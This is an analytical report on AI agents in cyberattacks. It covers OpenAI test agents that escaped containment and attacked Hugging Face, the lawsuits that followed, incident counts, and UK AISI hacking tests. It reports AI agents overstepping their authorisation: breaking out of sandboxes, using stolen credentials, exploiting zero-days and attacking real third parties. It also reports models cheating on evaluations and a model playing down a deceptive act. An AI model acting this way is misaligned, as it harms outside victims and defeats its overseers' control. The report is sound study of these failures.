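The researchers were only partly independent. They took no payment, but OpenAI set the period they could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about wording and redactions. The agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so the report can't establish who was to blame.

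The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once played down an obviously deceptive act. The researchers didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the descriptions of the agents' reasoning.

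### A containment failure or a new ability?

One interpretation of the incident is that OpenAI failed to contain its models, which would make the attack better evidence about the company's precautions than about the models themselves. OpenAI removed most of the protections from models it was testing for hacking skills, gave tens of thousands of agents access to the same internal service, and resumed the tests within days of finding that agents had taken over that service. The day before it announced the attack, according to Axios, OpenAI also described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub.

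OpenAI's later experiments support this. When it repeated hacking tests with the instructions and software that customers get, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its previous level. The second model, which reviews risky actions, would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and it has the most to gain from them. Still, they are a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from a customer's coding assistant.

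But the agents also needed skill to get past the containment. They found zero-days in widely used commercial software, and when OpenAI blocked the first flaws, the agents found another within days. Then they broke into Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security staff. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, called the attack "very sophisticated" after reading Hugging Face's account (Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*).

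OpenAI considers the attack the first known case of a group of agents acting offensively without permission. That claim is a little doubtful, because OpenAI's own table of earlier events includes agents using strangers' Hugging Face tokens in May, though on a much smaller scale. OpenAI expects criminals and spies to start using similar groups deliberately soon.

Hugging Face describes the change more narrowly, as "a step increase in the number of paths an attacker can test". That fits the evidence well. The agents started with stolen credentials, as many of the criminals in earlier cases did, and succeeded by trying thousands of things and sharing what worked. Nobody has compared them with a team of human experts given the same four days. Wijk and colleagues say they can't tell without more experiments how difficult some of the agents' achievements were.

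The cost of the attack is also unknown, because OpenAI has not said what it spent on the agents. The researchers used about $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol just to analyse what the agents had done. An ordinary criminal could not have afforded an attack like this in July 2026, and had no access to the research model that carried out most of the attack.

The two readings are compatible, because how strong a sandbox needs to be depends on the models inside it. OpenAI's environment relied on an assumption about what a model could break, and by May the agents' behavior had started to show that the assumption was out of date. The ability was new, but OpenAI had two months of evidence for it and failed to act on that evidence.

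If so, stronger containment will help for a while, but the problem will return with a better model. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents. A developer would also have to train models to stop when a task can't be done within the rules. OpenAI plans to work on both and to monitor its models' written reasoning more closely. Monitoring might have worked well here, since the agents discussed their cheating openly.

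### California's lawsuit

On 3 August, within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, a coalition of 15 American states demanded more information from the company (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama opened its own investigation later that month and issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

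California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Bonta already had some influence over the company because, according to KQED, its change to a for-profit structure was tied to an agreement with him.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* mainly argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising secure testing and constant oversight that it did not provide, and that its testing is a public nuisance under state law because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up profits from the practices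 he considers risky.

The complaint fully adopts the containment reading. It dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. Much of this agrees with OpenAI's own report, in which the company concedes that it could have responded faster to some early signs. But OpenAI also blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", and the court may have to decide how unexpected it was.

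California's best evidence on that point may be the complaint's claim that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint mentions attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases with health information. If most of the 80 incidents were like these, the Hugging Face attack was not an isolated event. But the figure could also include many minor cases, such as an agent opening a web page it wasn't supposed to see. The complaint says OpenAI has refused to provide details of all the incidents, so outsiders can't tell how many were serious.

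California writes in its complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company began investigating after its own alert on 19 July and discovered the connection to the attack when it talked to Hugging Face the next day. The difference may matter to a court assessing OpenAI's monitoring, although the alert came six days after the attack had ended.

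OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and said the company had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office, but the complaint says it resisted subpoenas. The argument about other labs may not help OpenAI much, because if the whole industry knew that models could behave this way, it is harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

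No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations. On 22 November, Bonta repeated the main ones in a newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By early December, no ruling or settlement had been made public.

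## How many attacks are on record, and how strong the evidence is

OpenAI's agents left records that outside researchers could read, but the evidence for most attacks attributed to AI is much weaker. Individual cases also don't show how common such attacks are, because companies tend to write about the remarkable ones. The best available counts come from a catalogue of published reports, a study of accounts that Anthropic banned, and statements by government agencies.

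### A catalogue of 289 reports

Miessler built *AI Hacking Incidents* in the autumn of 2026 to find out how much attackers use AI. On 17 November it listed 289 attacks since January 2023, drawn from 240 sources. Each entry is one operation in which an AI company, a security firm, a government or the press has stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. The catalogue also records whether the AI only assisted a person or did some of the attack itself.

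| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The number of attacks in which AI did some of the work rose about sixfold between 2025 and 2026, while the number of others rose by less than half, from 67 to 98. The catalogue lists 92 attacks since 2023 in which AI did some of the work. It rates 67 of them as semi-autonomous and 25, or 9% of all entries, as run by the AI on its own.

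Many of the entries aren't intrusions. Judging by their titles, ten of the 27 for 2024 concern faked voices or faces, including a video call at the engineering firm Arup and a clone of the Ferrari chief executive's voice. Others concern North Koreans who applied for IT jobs under false identities. In a voice fraud, AI produces the voice and a person uses it to deceive someone, so the entry normally counts as assisted. Without those ten entries, the 2024 figure would still be zero out of 17. Removing such frauds from the 2026 entries would raise the share above 45%.

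The entries also differ greatly in size. The five state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI named in February 2024 each have an entry, although they used ChatGPT mostly for research, translation and simple scripts. A campaign against 30 organisations, such as GTG-1002's, would also count as one entry, so the totals are a poor measure of the number of victims.

#### What "confirmed" means

The catalogue grades the evidence that each attacker used AI. In the 146 entries (51%) rated as confirmed, the AI company, the victim, a government or the main investigator says that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as usage logs, recovered prompts or malware that contacts a model. Another 110 (38%) have strong evidence, which means a credible firm or agency inferred AI use from traces such as the style of the code. The remaining 33 (11%) are only suspected, because the evidence is thin, second-hand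 or an attacker's own claim.

A case can count as "confirmed" with only one company as its source. Of the 289 entries, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 come only from an incident database. Even if all 57 are among the 146 confirmed cases, the other 89 confirmed cases (61%) lack a second independent publisher.

The grade also covers only whether the attacker used AI, not how much the AI did. In a case like the intrusion at the internet provider, Microsoft couldn't tell which steps the agents had performed, so the degree of autonomy is a guess even if the case earns the top grade. The 45% is therefore less certain than the grades might suggest.

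### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

A company that bans hundreds of accounts will publish details of only a few. Guru and colleagues studied a much larger group, the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 and had enough information to analyse. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found these accounts. The researchers summarised what people had used each account to do and matched those actions to MITRE's catalogue of attack methods, which gave them 13,873 observations.

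Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools, nearly always malware, and 65% used it to disguise files or code. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of the observations. Over the year, requests shifted slightly towards work inside a victim's network. Attempts to list the user accounts there rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data rose by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and tool development by 12%.

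These numbers are much lower than the catalogue's 45%, partly because lateral movement is only one kind of attack work and partly because the study ended months before agent frameworks spread in the autumn. Published cases are probably also more advanced than ordinary misuse, because few articles cover things like a user being banned for asking Claude to disguise malware.

#### The risk score

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the attacker posed, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Because the points are added rather than multiplied, someone who gets Claude to write working ransomware but never uses it can still score high. The score helps Anthropic spot dangerous users early but doesn't predict whether their attacks will succeed.

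The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The researchers think AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, but acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. If Anthropic's investigators had learned to recognise agents at work inside a network, they would have banned more of the people running them. They would also have known more about those people, making their accounts more likely to enter the study.

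The study's most surprising result is that technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill would statistically account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. The number of techniques an attacker used was just as poor a guide. This supports Anthropic's view that unskilled people can get dangerous help from Claude, but it depends on how well the company can judge skill from a person's requests, since an expert who leaves everything to Claude may look much like a beginner.

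Lateral movement was the best sign of a high score. Accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But the scoring gives such activities a high weight, which partly accounts for this result.

### What governments have confirmed

Government agencies hear from victims who may never deal with an AI company or security firm. In November 2026, several agencies announced that AI agents had attacked targets in their countries.

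#### Switzerland

On 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre announced the country's first confirmed cases. According to the agency's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, attackers had used agent frameworks against companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors. The agency said that such agents exploit weak passwords and known vulnerabilities, and can switch methods when a defence blocks them. It advised companies to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours.

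In its statement, the agency said that every attack it knew of had succeeded, but it did not say how many there were. The next day, Inside IT's *Cyberangriffe mit KI* (2026) reported a "100%" success rate in its headline, but the rate soon fell.

| Date of count | Attacks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | No number given | All |
| 26 November | 5 | 4 |
| 2 December | 10 | 3 |
| Shortly afterwards | 12 | 4, including a paid test |

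The agency's director, Florian Schütz, gave the second count in a broadcast interview. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) adds that three of the five attacks targeted critical infrastructure and that two of those succeeded but caused no major disruption. The agency didn't explain why the count had changed.

Netzwoche's *KI-Agenten greifen zehn Schweizer Institutionen an* (2026) lists six cantonal authorities, two financial companies, an IT provider and an educational institution as targets by 2 December. The number of successful attacks had dropped from four to three, which is impossible if both counts cover the same kind of victim. The later count probably includes only critical infrastructure, whereas the first five cases included small and medium-sized companies that had come forward voluntarily.

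Inside IT's *KI-Agenten attackieren kritische Schweizer Infrastruktur* (2026) reports a count of twelve cyberattacks. One of them was authorised testing under a bug bounty programme, in which an organisation pays researchers to find its security flaws. The researchers got in and collected their reward.

A success rate from so few cases means little. A target is also much more likely to notice an agent that steals its data than one that tries a few passwords and leaves, so people tend to find failed attacks later, once they know what to look for.

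The agency also said that the number of agents "accessible via the internet", such as ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI, had almost doubled since October, though this is a count of available tools, not of attacks.

#### India

CERT-In, India's national computer emergency team, warned about AI-driven attacks in April 2026 but reported no specific incidents, according to OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). By the autumn it had specific incidents to report. Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) reports that the agency first warned of a campaign against financial firms on 9 October and updated the warning in early November. The targets included digital lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges.

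On 20 November, CERT-In issued another warning, which it rated critical. The warning, published in its *Advisories*, describes two sets of incidents. In one, attackers changed business records or approval rules so that a company's normal payment system sent money to the wrong people. For example, if someone replaced a fuel supplier's bank details in Pellworth Haulage's accounts, the next payment would go to the thief and still pass every check. In "separate threat-hunting activities", meaning searches for intruders carried out without waiting for a victim's report, CERT-In found agent frameworks being used against companies, government bodies and universities.

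Press coverage conflated the two. The headline of The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) attributes the payments to AI, but the advisory of 20 November does not. However, the article quotes an earlier CERT-In advisory that supports the link for the financial campaign, stating that agents had cut the time between entry and final damage "from days to a few hours". There is therefore official evidence of AI in the attacks on financial firms, but not in the newer payment frauds elsewhere.

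CERT-In did not say how much money the attackers took. The public statements are therefore good evidence that such attacks occurred in India, but they can't be used to count the attacks.

CERT-In also disclosed that AI agents under research and evaluation had exceeded their authorisation and entered systems without permission. Companies other than OpenAI had similar incidents. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems in security tests during the summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. It isn't obvious where such cases belong in a catalogue of attackers who used AI, because nobody meant to attack anyone.

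#### Britain

British officials' assessments are harder to reconcile. In late September, software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but cyberattacks had not risen comparably. On 3 November, experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly found flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the British NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but gave no figures.

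Both assessments could be right if attackers were switching to AI tools. If someone attacked Pellworth's gateway with an ordinary scanner last year and with ARTEX this year, the number of AI-assisted attacks would rise by one while the yearly total stayed the same. Reports also take time to reach an agency, so the earlier assessments may have missed the start of the rise.

### How investigators tell that AI was involved

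Suppose a company called Pellworth Haulage has been hacked and wants to know whether an AI agent did it. Its own logs record which machines the intruder reached and when, but not who or what chose each step. Better evidence usually exists outside the company, but Pellworth may never see it.

#### Logs and recovered files

An AI company can see what an attacker asked its model to do. If the attacker used a tool such as Claude Code, the company's logs can also include the commands the model wrote and the results it received. These records are the most direct evidence of which decisions the model made.

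However, the logs cover only the company's own service, so they omit whatever the attacker did by hand or with another company's model. They also include the model's false reports of success. The company has to judge whether the user was an authorised tester or a criminal. Outsiders can rarely check any of this, which was one of the main complaints about Anthropic's report on GTG-1002.

Files from an attacker's own server can fill some of these gaps. They may cover several models, and the investigators who find them often have no connection to the AI company. Gambit used such files to count the commands in the Mexican case, and Perplexity used them to follow Cairn's agents from task to task. But agents exaggerate in their own notes too, and only careless attackers leave such files in the open.

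#### Style and speed

When investigators have only the malware, they look in the code for signs of a language model, such as the long comments and invented severity score that Google found in May. Entries with this kind of evidence usually get the grade "strong".

Comments that a model writes in its code can be a clue that malware was written with AI, but an attacker can delete them in seconds. Such clues also become less useful as more programmers use AI. If most new software contains some AI-written code, finding some in malware will show only that its author uses AI, as most programmers do.

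Speed is the most noticeable sign that an attacker used a language model, but probably also the easiest to misread. The University of Lugano, one of the Swiss victims, lost data on about 8,000 users in mid-November. Its operations director, Alan Valnegri, said that an automated agent had apparently searched the network and used a flaw in a form-building program. According to Netzwoche, the logs showed that the intruder had opened all the files at the same time, which suggested an automated attack. That is good evidence of automation, but a short script can do this without a language model.

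Such a log is stronger evidence of an agent when agents carry out a larger share of all intrusions. Suppose agents carried out 10 of 100 intrusions, and nine of those 10 show a burst of file access like Lugano's. Suppose 27 of the other 90 also show one, because the attackers used scripts. An investigator who blamed an agent for every burst would be right in 9 of 36 cases, or 25%. If agents carried out 50 of the 100 intrusions, and the same proportion of each group showed bursts, the investigator would be right in 45 of 60 cases, or 75%.

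These invented numbers illustrate a real problem. Investigators need to know how common agents are to interpret the logs, but the counts of agent attacks depend partly on those interpretations, so investigators who expect agents will count more of them.

The order of events can be more informative than their speed, as with the small adjustments after each failure at the internet provider. But an agent told to work slowly might not show that pattern.

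### Which attacks the record misses

Much of the public information about AI-run attacks comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which investigate misuse and publish what they find, so their models and customers appear often. The catalogue names a model in only 119 of its 289 entries. Ranking models by how often they appear there would be misleading, because a company that investigates thoroughly makes its own model look more dangerous than a competitor's that nobody checks.

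Attacks using models that attackers run themselves are the largest gap in the record, because no AI company sees the requests. The British NCSC links the low cost of recent attacks to "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers also hide their customers from the company that made the model. If such an attacker breaks into Pellworth with a guessed password, cleans up and leaves, Pellworth will probably record an ordinary password attack. The attack frameworks are noisy for now, so they are easy to detect, but the NCSC warns that future ones may be quieter.

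Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, which can lead them to exaggerate. In *Anthropic Catches Attackers Using Agents In The Act* (2025), the research firm Forrester complained of "security vendor hype about AI-powered attacks", though it considered Anthropic's disclosure important. A hacked company may also prefer blaming an AI agent to admitting that it hadn't installed an update. Government agencies don't have a product to sell, but they want companies to take their advice, which may also give them a reason to exaggerate.

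Mexican authorities denied breaches that Gambit had described in detail, so anyone who keeps a database of attacks has to decide whom to believe. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) treats the breach as having happened despite the denial, and its explanation for doing so is AI-generated. An incident tracker at MIT also uses a language model to classify its reports. According to the tracker, voluntary reporting biases the sample and trends are only "indicative".

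#### Growing attention

People also find more cases when they are looking for them. The Swiss total rose from five on 26 November to ten on 2 December, and some of that increase probably came from organisations that had now heard what to report. Miessler assembled his catalogue over a few weeks in late 2026, years after the older cases, some of which may have been hard to find by then.

News coverage can change the mix of recorded cases as well as their number. In early 2024, a Chinese group's use of ChatGPT to translate technical papers made the news. Few people would write about that now. If attacks in which AI only assists drop out of the news as they become ordinary, the share of recorded attacks in which AI does the work will rise even if attackers haven't changed their behaviour.

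This probably explains some of the rise to 45%, but it can't easily explain the zero in 2024. If a model had broken into a company by itself that year, it would have been major news, and an investigator who found the case would have had good reason to publish it. Anthropic's study also found a shift in the same direction among accounts, most of which never made the news. The increase is therefore much better supported than any particular percentage.

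A more reliable figure would require examining every intrusion in a group of organisations, including the routine ones. Switzerland has part of such a system, because operators of critical infrastructure must report attacks to the government. Penta's *AI-powered cyberattacks* gives figures of 145 mandatory reports and about 29,000 voluntary ones for the second half of 2025. That is about 11 mandatory reports every two weeks. Ten attacks by agents in roughly two weeks would be a large share of these, if all ten were mandatory reports and the usual rate hadn't changed.

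The Swiss NCSC's *Use of AI in vulnerability management* (May 2026) said that the actual scale of autonomous attacks "remains unclear". Mandatory reporting could help to measure it, but victims would still have to recognise an agent from only a log like Lugano's.

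## What controlled tests show about the models' hacking ability

In a controlled test, the testers choose the model, decide what it knows at the start and count its failures. Investigators of a real attack can rarely tell from the victim's logs which model the attacker used, and they can't tell how often the same model would have failed elsewhere. Controlled tests therefore give a much clearer idea of what models can do, although most leave out the defenders who would normally try to stop an attack.

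Much of the public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023.

### Puzzles, exploits and simulated networks

The most basic test is a capture-the-flag challenge. The testers hide a short secret text in a small system with a weakness, and the model passes if it retrieves the text. They might copy one page of Pellworth Haulage's website and leave a flaw in the login form. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 96 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually require ten years' experience in cybersecurity. Such tasks are easy to repeat and score. But the model is given a system known to have a weakness, and it doesn't have to find its way through a whole company's network.

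Exploit-writing tests are closer to the work of GTG-10007, the group that searched for zero-days with Claude. ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, gives the model a particular flaw to exploit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, in which the model has to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. A pass shows that the model can write an exploit, but not that it could continue an attack once inside a company's network.

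Researchers test that later work in a cyber range, a simulated network that can be attacked safely. The model has to take over one machine after another. The designers of AISI's early ranges planted a chain of flaws that led to the goal. The networks had no security staff or defensive software, and the model could set off any number of alarms without consequences. At a real company, a technician may disconnect the machine after a single alarm.

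Comparisons with human professionals usually measure time. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. According to Digital Today, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to complete a task that AISI estimated could take an expert about 12 hours. That is about 70 times as fast, but it is one task, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly. The time taken on one task also doesn't show how a model would compare with a team of professionals attacking a defended company.

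Test scores can overstate or understate a model's hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so models may have passed some tests by exploiting loopholes. Testers also usually limit the number of tokens (short pieces of text) a model may process, and recent models often do better with a higher limit.

### From beginner tasks to a small company's network

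By early 2024, tests of GPT-4 had found only limited hacking ability. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded at them 73% of the time.

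Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a range that resembles a small company's network, with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in first. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

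Soon afterwards, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in three. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference. The newer Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had failed there because it got stuck on the ordinary computers, so its failure was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial systems.

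GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest puzzles, close to Mythos Preview's 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in models' ability to program and work independently. If so, a developer can't prevent it by leaving hacking out of a model's training, and other companies' models should eventually reach the same level.

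### Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range

AISI then spent five months building and securing a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The British NCSC helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Its corporate, management and research systems are separate, administrators work from a dedicated machine, and the computers run security software. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as finding out whether a model can discover an attack route nobody planted.

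The model started on a machine connected to the network but had no credentials for the company's systems. AISI instructed it only to gain administrator control of the research systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
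| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

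Twelve successes in a row don't prove that GPT-6 Astra never fails. A model with an 80% success rate would still have about a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Astra's figure also leaves out runs that didn't finish, and it would be lower if AISI counted those as failures. But neither point could explain the difference between its results and those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Both Astra models also formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this way of working in its earlier ranges.

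#### What made the test easier than a real attack

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, as well as a set of built-in Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation. The systems also lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. The security software worked automatically, but no person or AI was looking for intruders or responding to alerts. Unlike most companies' networks, this one was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines, though careless users and old machines would probably have helped the attacker.

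A mistake in a router's settings also helped the models by letting them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. The test's designers had meant them to complete that stage, and the result doesn't show that they would have managed it. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. The test therefore supports the claim that the Astra models are better hackers than GPT-5.6 Sol more strongly than the claim that they could break into a well-protected company from outside.

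The lack of defenders matters because the attacks were slow. A security team would have plenty of time to notice a fifteen-hour attack, and defenders at the internet provider Microsoft described contained the intrusion there after a few hours. But an attack on Pellworth that began on a Friday evening could be over by Saturday lunchtime, two days before its technician came back to work. AISI also didn't measure how much the results could have improved with a person steering the model, better software around it or a larger budget.

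#### OpenAI's "Critical" level

AISI said the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. Under the criteria OpenAI gave in August 2026, a model reaches that level if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

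Zero Energy is reasonable evidence that the models can work from a general goal. The evidence on zero-days is more mixed. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, an exploit test, and found usable zero-days in browser and operating system targets by itself. But Irregular found that the model solved none of FrontierCyber's most difficult challenges, so the perfect ExploitBench score may mainly show that the test has become too easy.

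### A steady rise or a break?

A pass-or-fail test with many steps can make gradual progress look sudden. If an attack has 32 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish only about 3% of its attempts. If the next model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will finish about 52%. Real steps aren't independent, and a model can often retry a step that failed, but the same effect could make a moderate improvement look like a new ability when one model never solves a range and its successor always does.

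Irregular compared GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on tests with many separate tasks. The difference was large, but much smaller than in Zero Energy.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. Either there were too few challenges for small differences to mean much, or the human difficulty ratings don't match what is hard for the models.

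#### How long a task the models can complete

Researchers also track progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the revised rate, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, rather than nearly tripling. The revised estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI got a similar figure, 4.2 months, from METR's data on general software tasks, which fits the idea that hacking ability improves with programming ability.

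A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 but every 5.7 months since 2024. Ten professional security experts took part, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. According to Import AI (2026), the study's two best models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert a little over three hours. These horizons aren't comparable with AISI's, which require success 80% of the time, a much harder standard.

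Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went far beyond AISI's trend. If a model could handle 16-minute tasks in September 2025, about when Sonnet 4.5 came out, doubling every 4.7 months would take its successor to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacker among models at the time, so the true trend was probably somewhat higher, but hardly high enough to explain Mythos Preview's results.

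In May 2026, AISI left open whether the two models were an isolated break from the trend or the start of a faster one. The longest task in its tests takes an expert 12 hours, so the tests can't measure how well a model would do on a task that takes a week. AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task, because without that limit the models passed too many tasks for it to calculate a horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit.

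Progress seems to have been speeding up already before an unusually large jump in April 2026, so the results don't fit a long period of little progress followed by one break. In December, Britain's NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). "Step change" fairly describes the difference between failing Zero Energy every time and solving it every time, but a rapid, continuous rise could also produce that result.

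### Which models the attackers used

In the cyber cases that Anthropic reported in September 2026, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the stronger Fable or Mythos. The report's only case of misuse involving the stronger models was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their answers without permission.

Other accounts of attacks also name models that had done worse in tests than the best models of the time, except where the attack started inside a test.

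| Incidents | Models involved | Test results |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cases, December 2025 to August 2026 | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of 32 steps on The Last Ones |
| Attacks with ARTEX, autumn 2026 | Mostly DeepSeek's Flash models | V4-Pro, another DeepSeek model, did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July 2026 | An internal research model; GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time |
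| Unsanctioned attack during an AISI test, 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | The earlier Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's first ranges |

AISI described the last of these as sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. It later examined why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software or suppliers they trust. So the strongest models have taken part in unauthorised attacks, but not because criminals or spies had obtained them.

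Matching models to attacks in this way is imprecise because Opus is a series of models, and a later Opus may be as good at hacking as an early Mythos. Also, Anthropic can report only the misuse it has found.

GTG-1002 ran its espionage campaign in September 2025, seven months before any model finished The Last Ones, so the jump in ability in April 2026 can't have caused it. That jump probably had little to do with most of the attacks in Anthropic's later report either. If better models made these attacks possible, the improvement must have come earlier, during the rise that had brought the first successes at expert-level puzzles by 2025.

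A model that can't complete a 20-hour attack may still manage many of its parts. Sonnet 4.5 was reliable only on 16-minute tasks, but a model of that period did most of the work in GTG-1002's espionage campaign, though most of the attacks failed. GTG-1002's framework gave each instance of Claude a narrow job, and people reviewed the results. The cheap harness in the Booz Allen test that Constantin reported helped weaker models in a similar way.

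### Why misuse lags behind the tests

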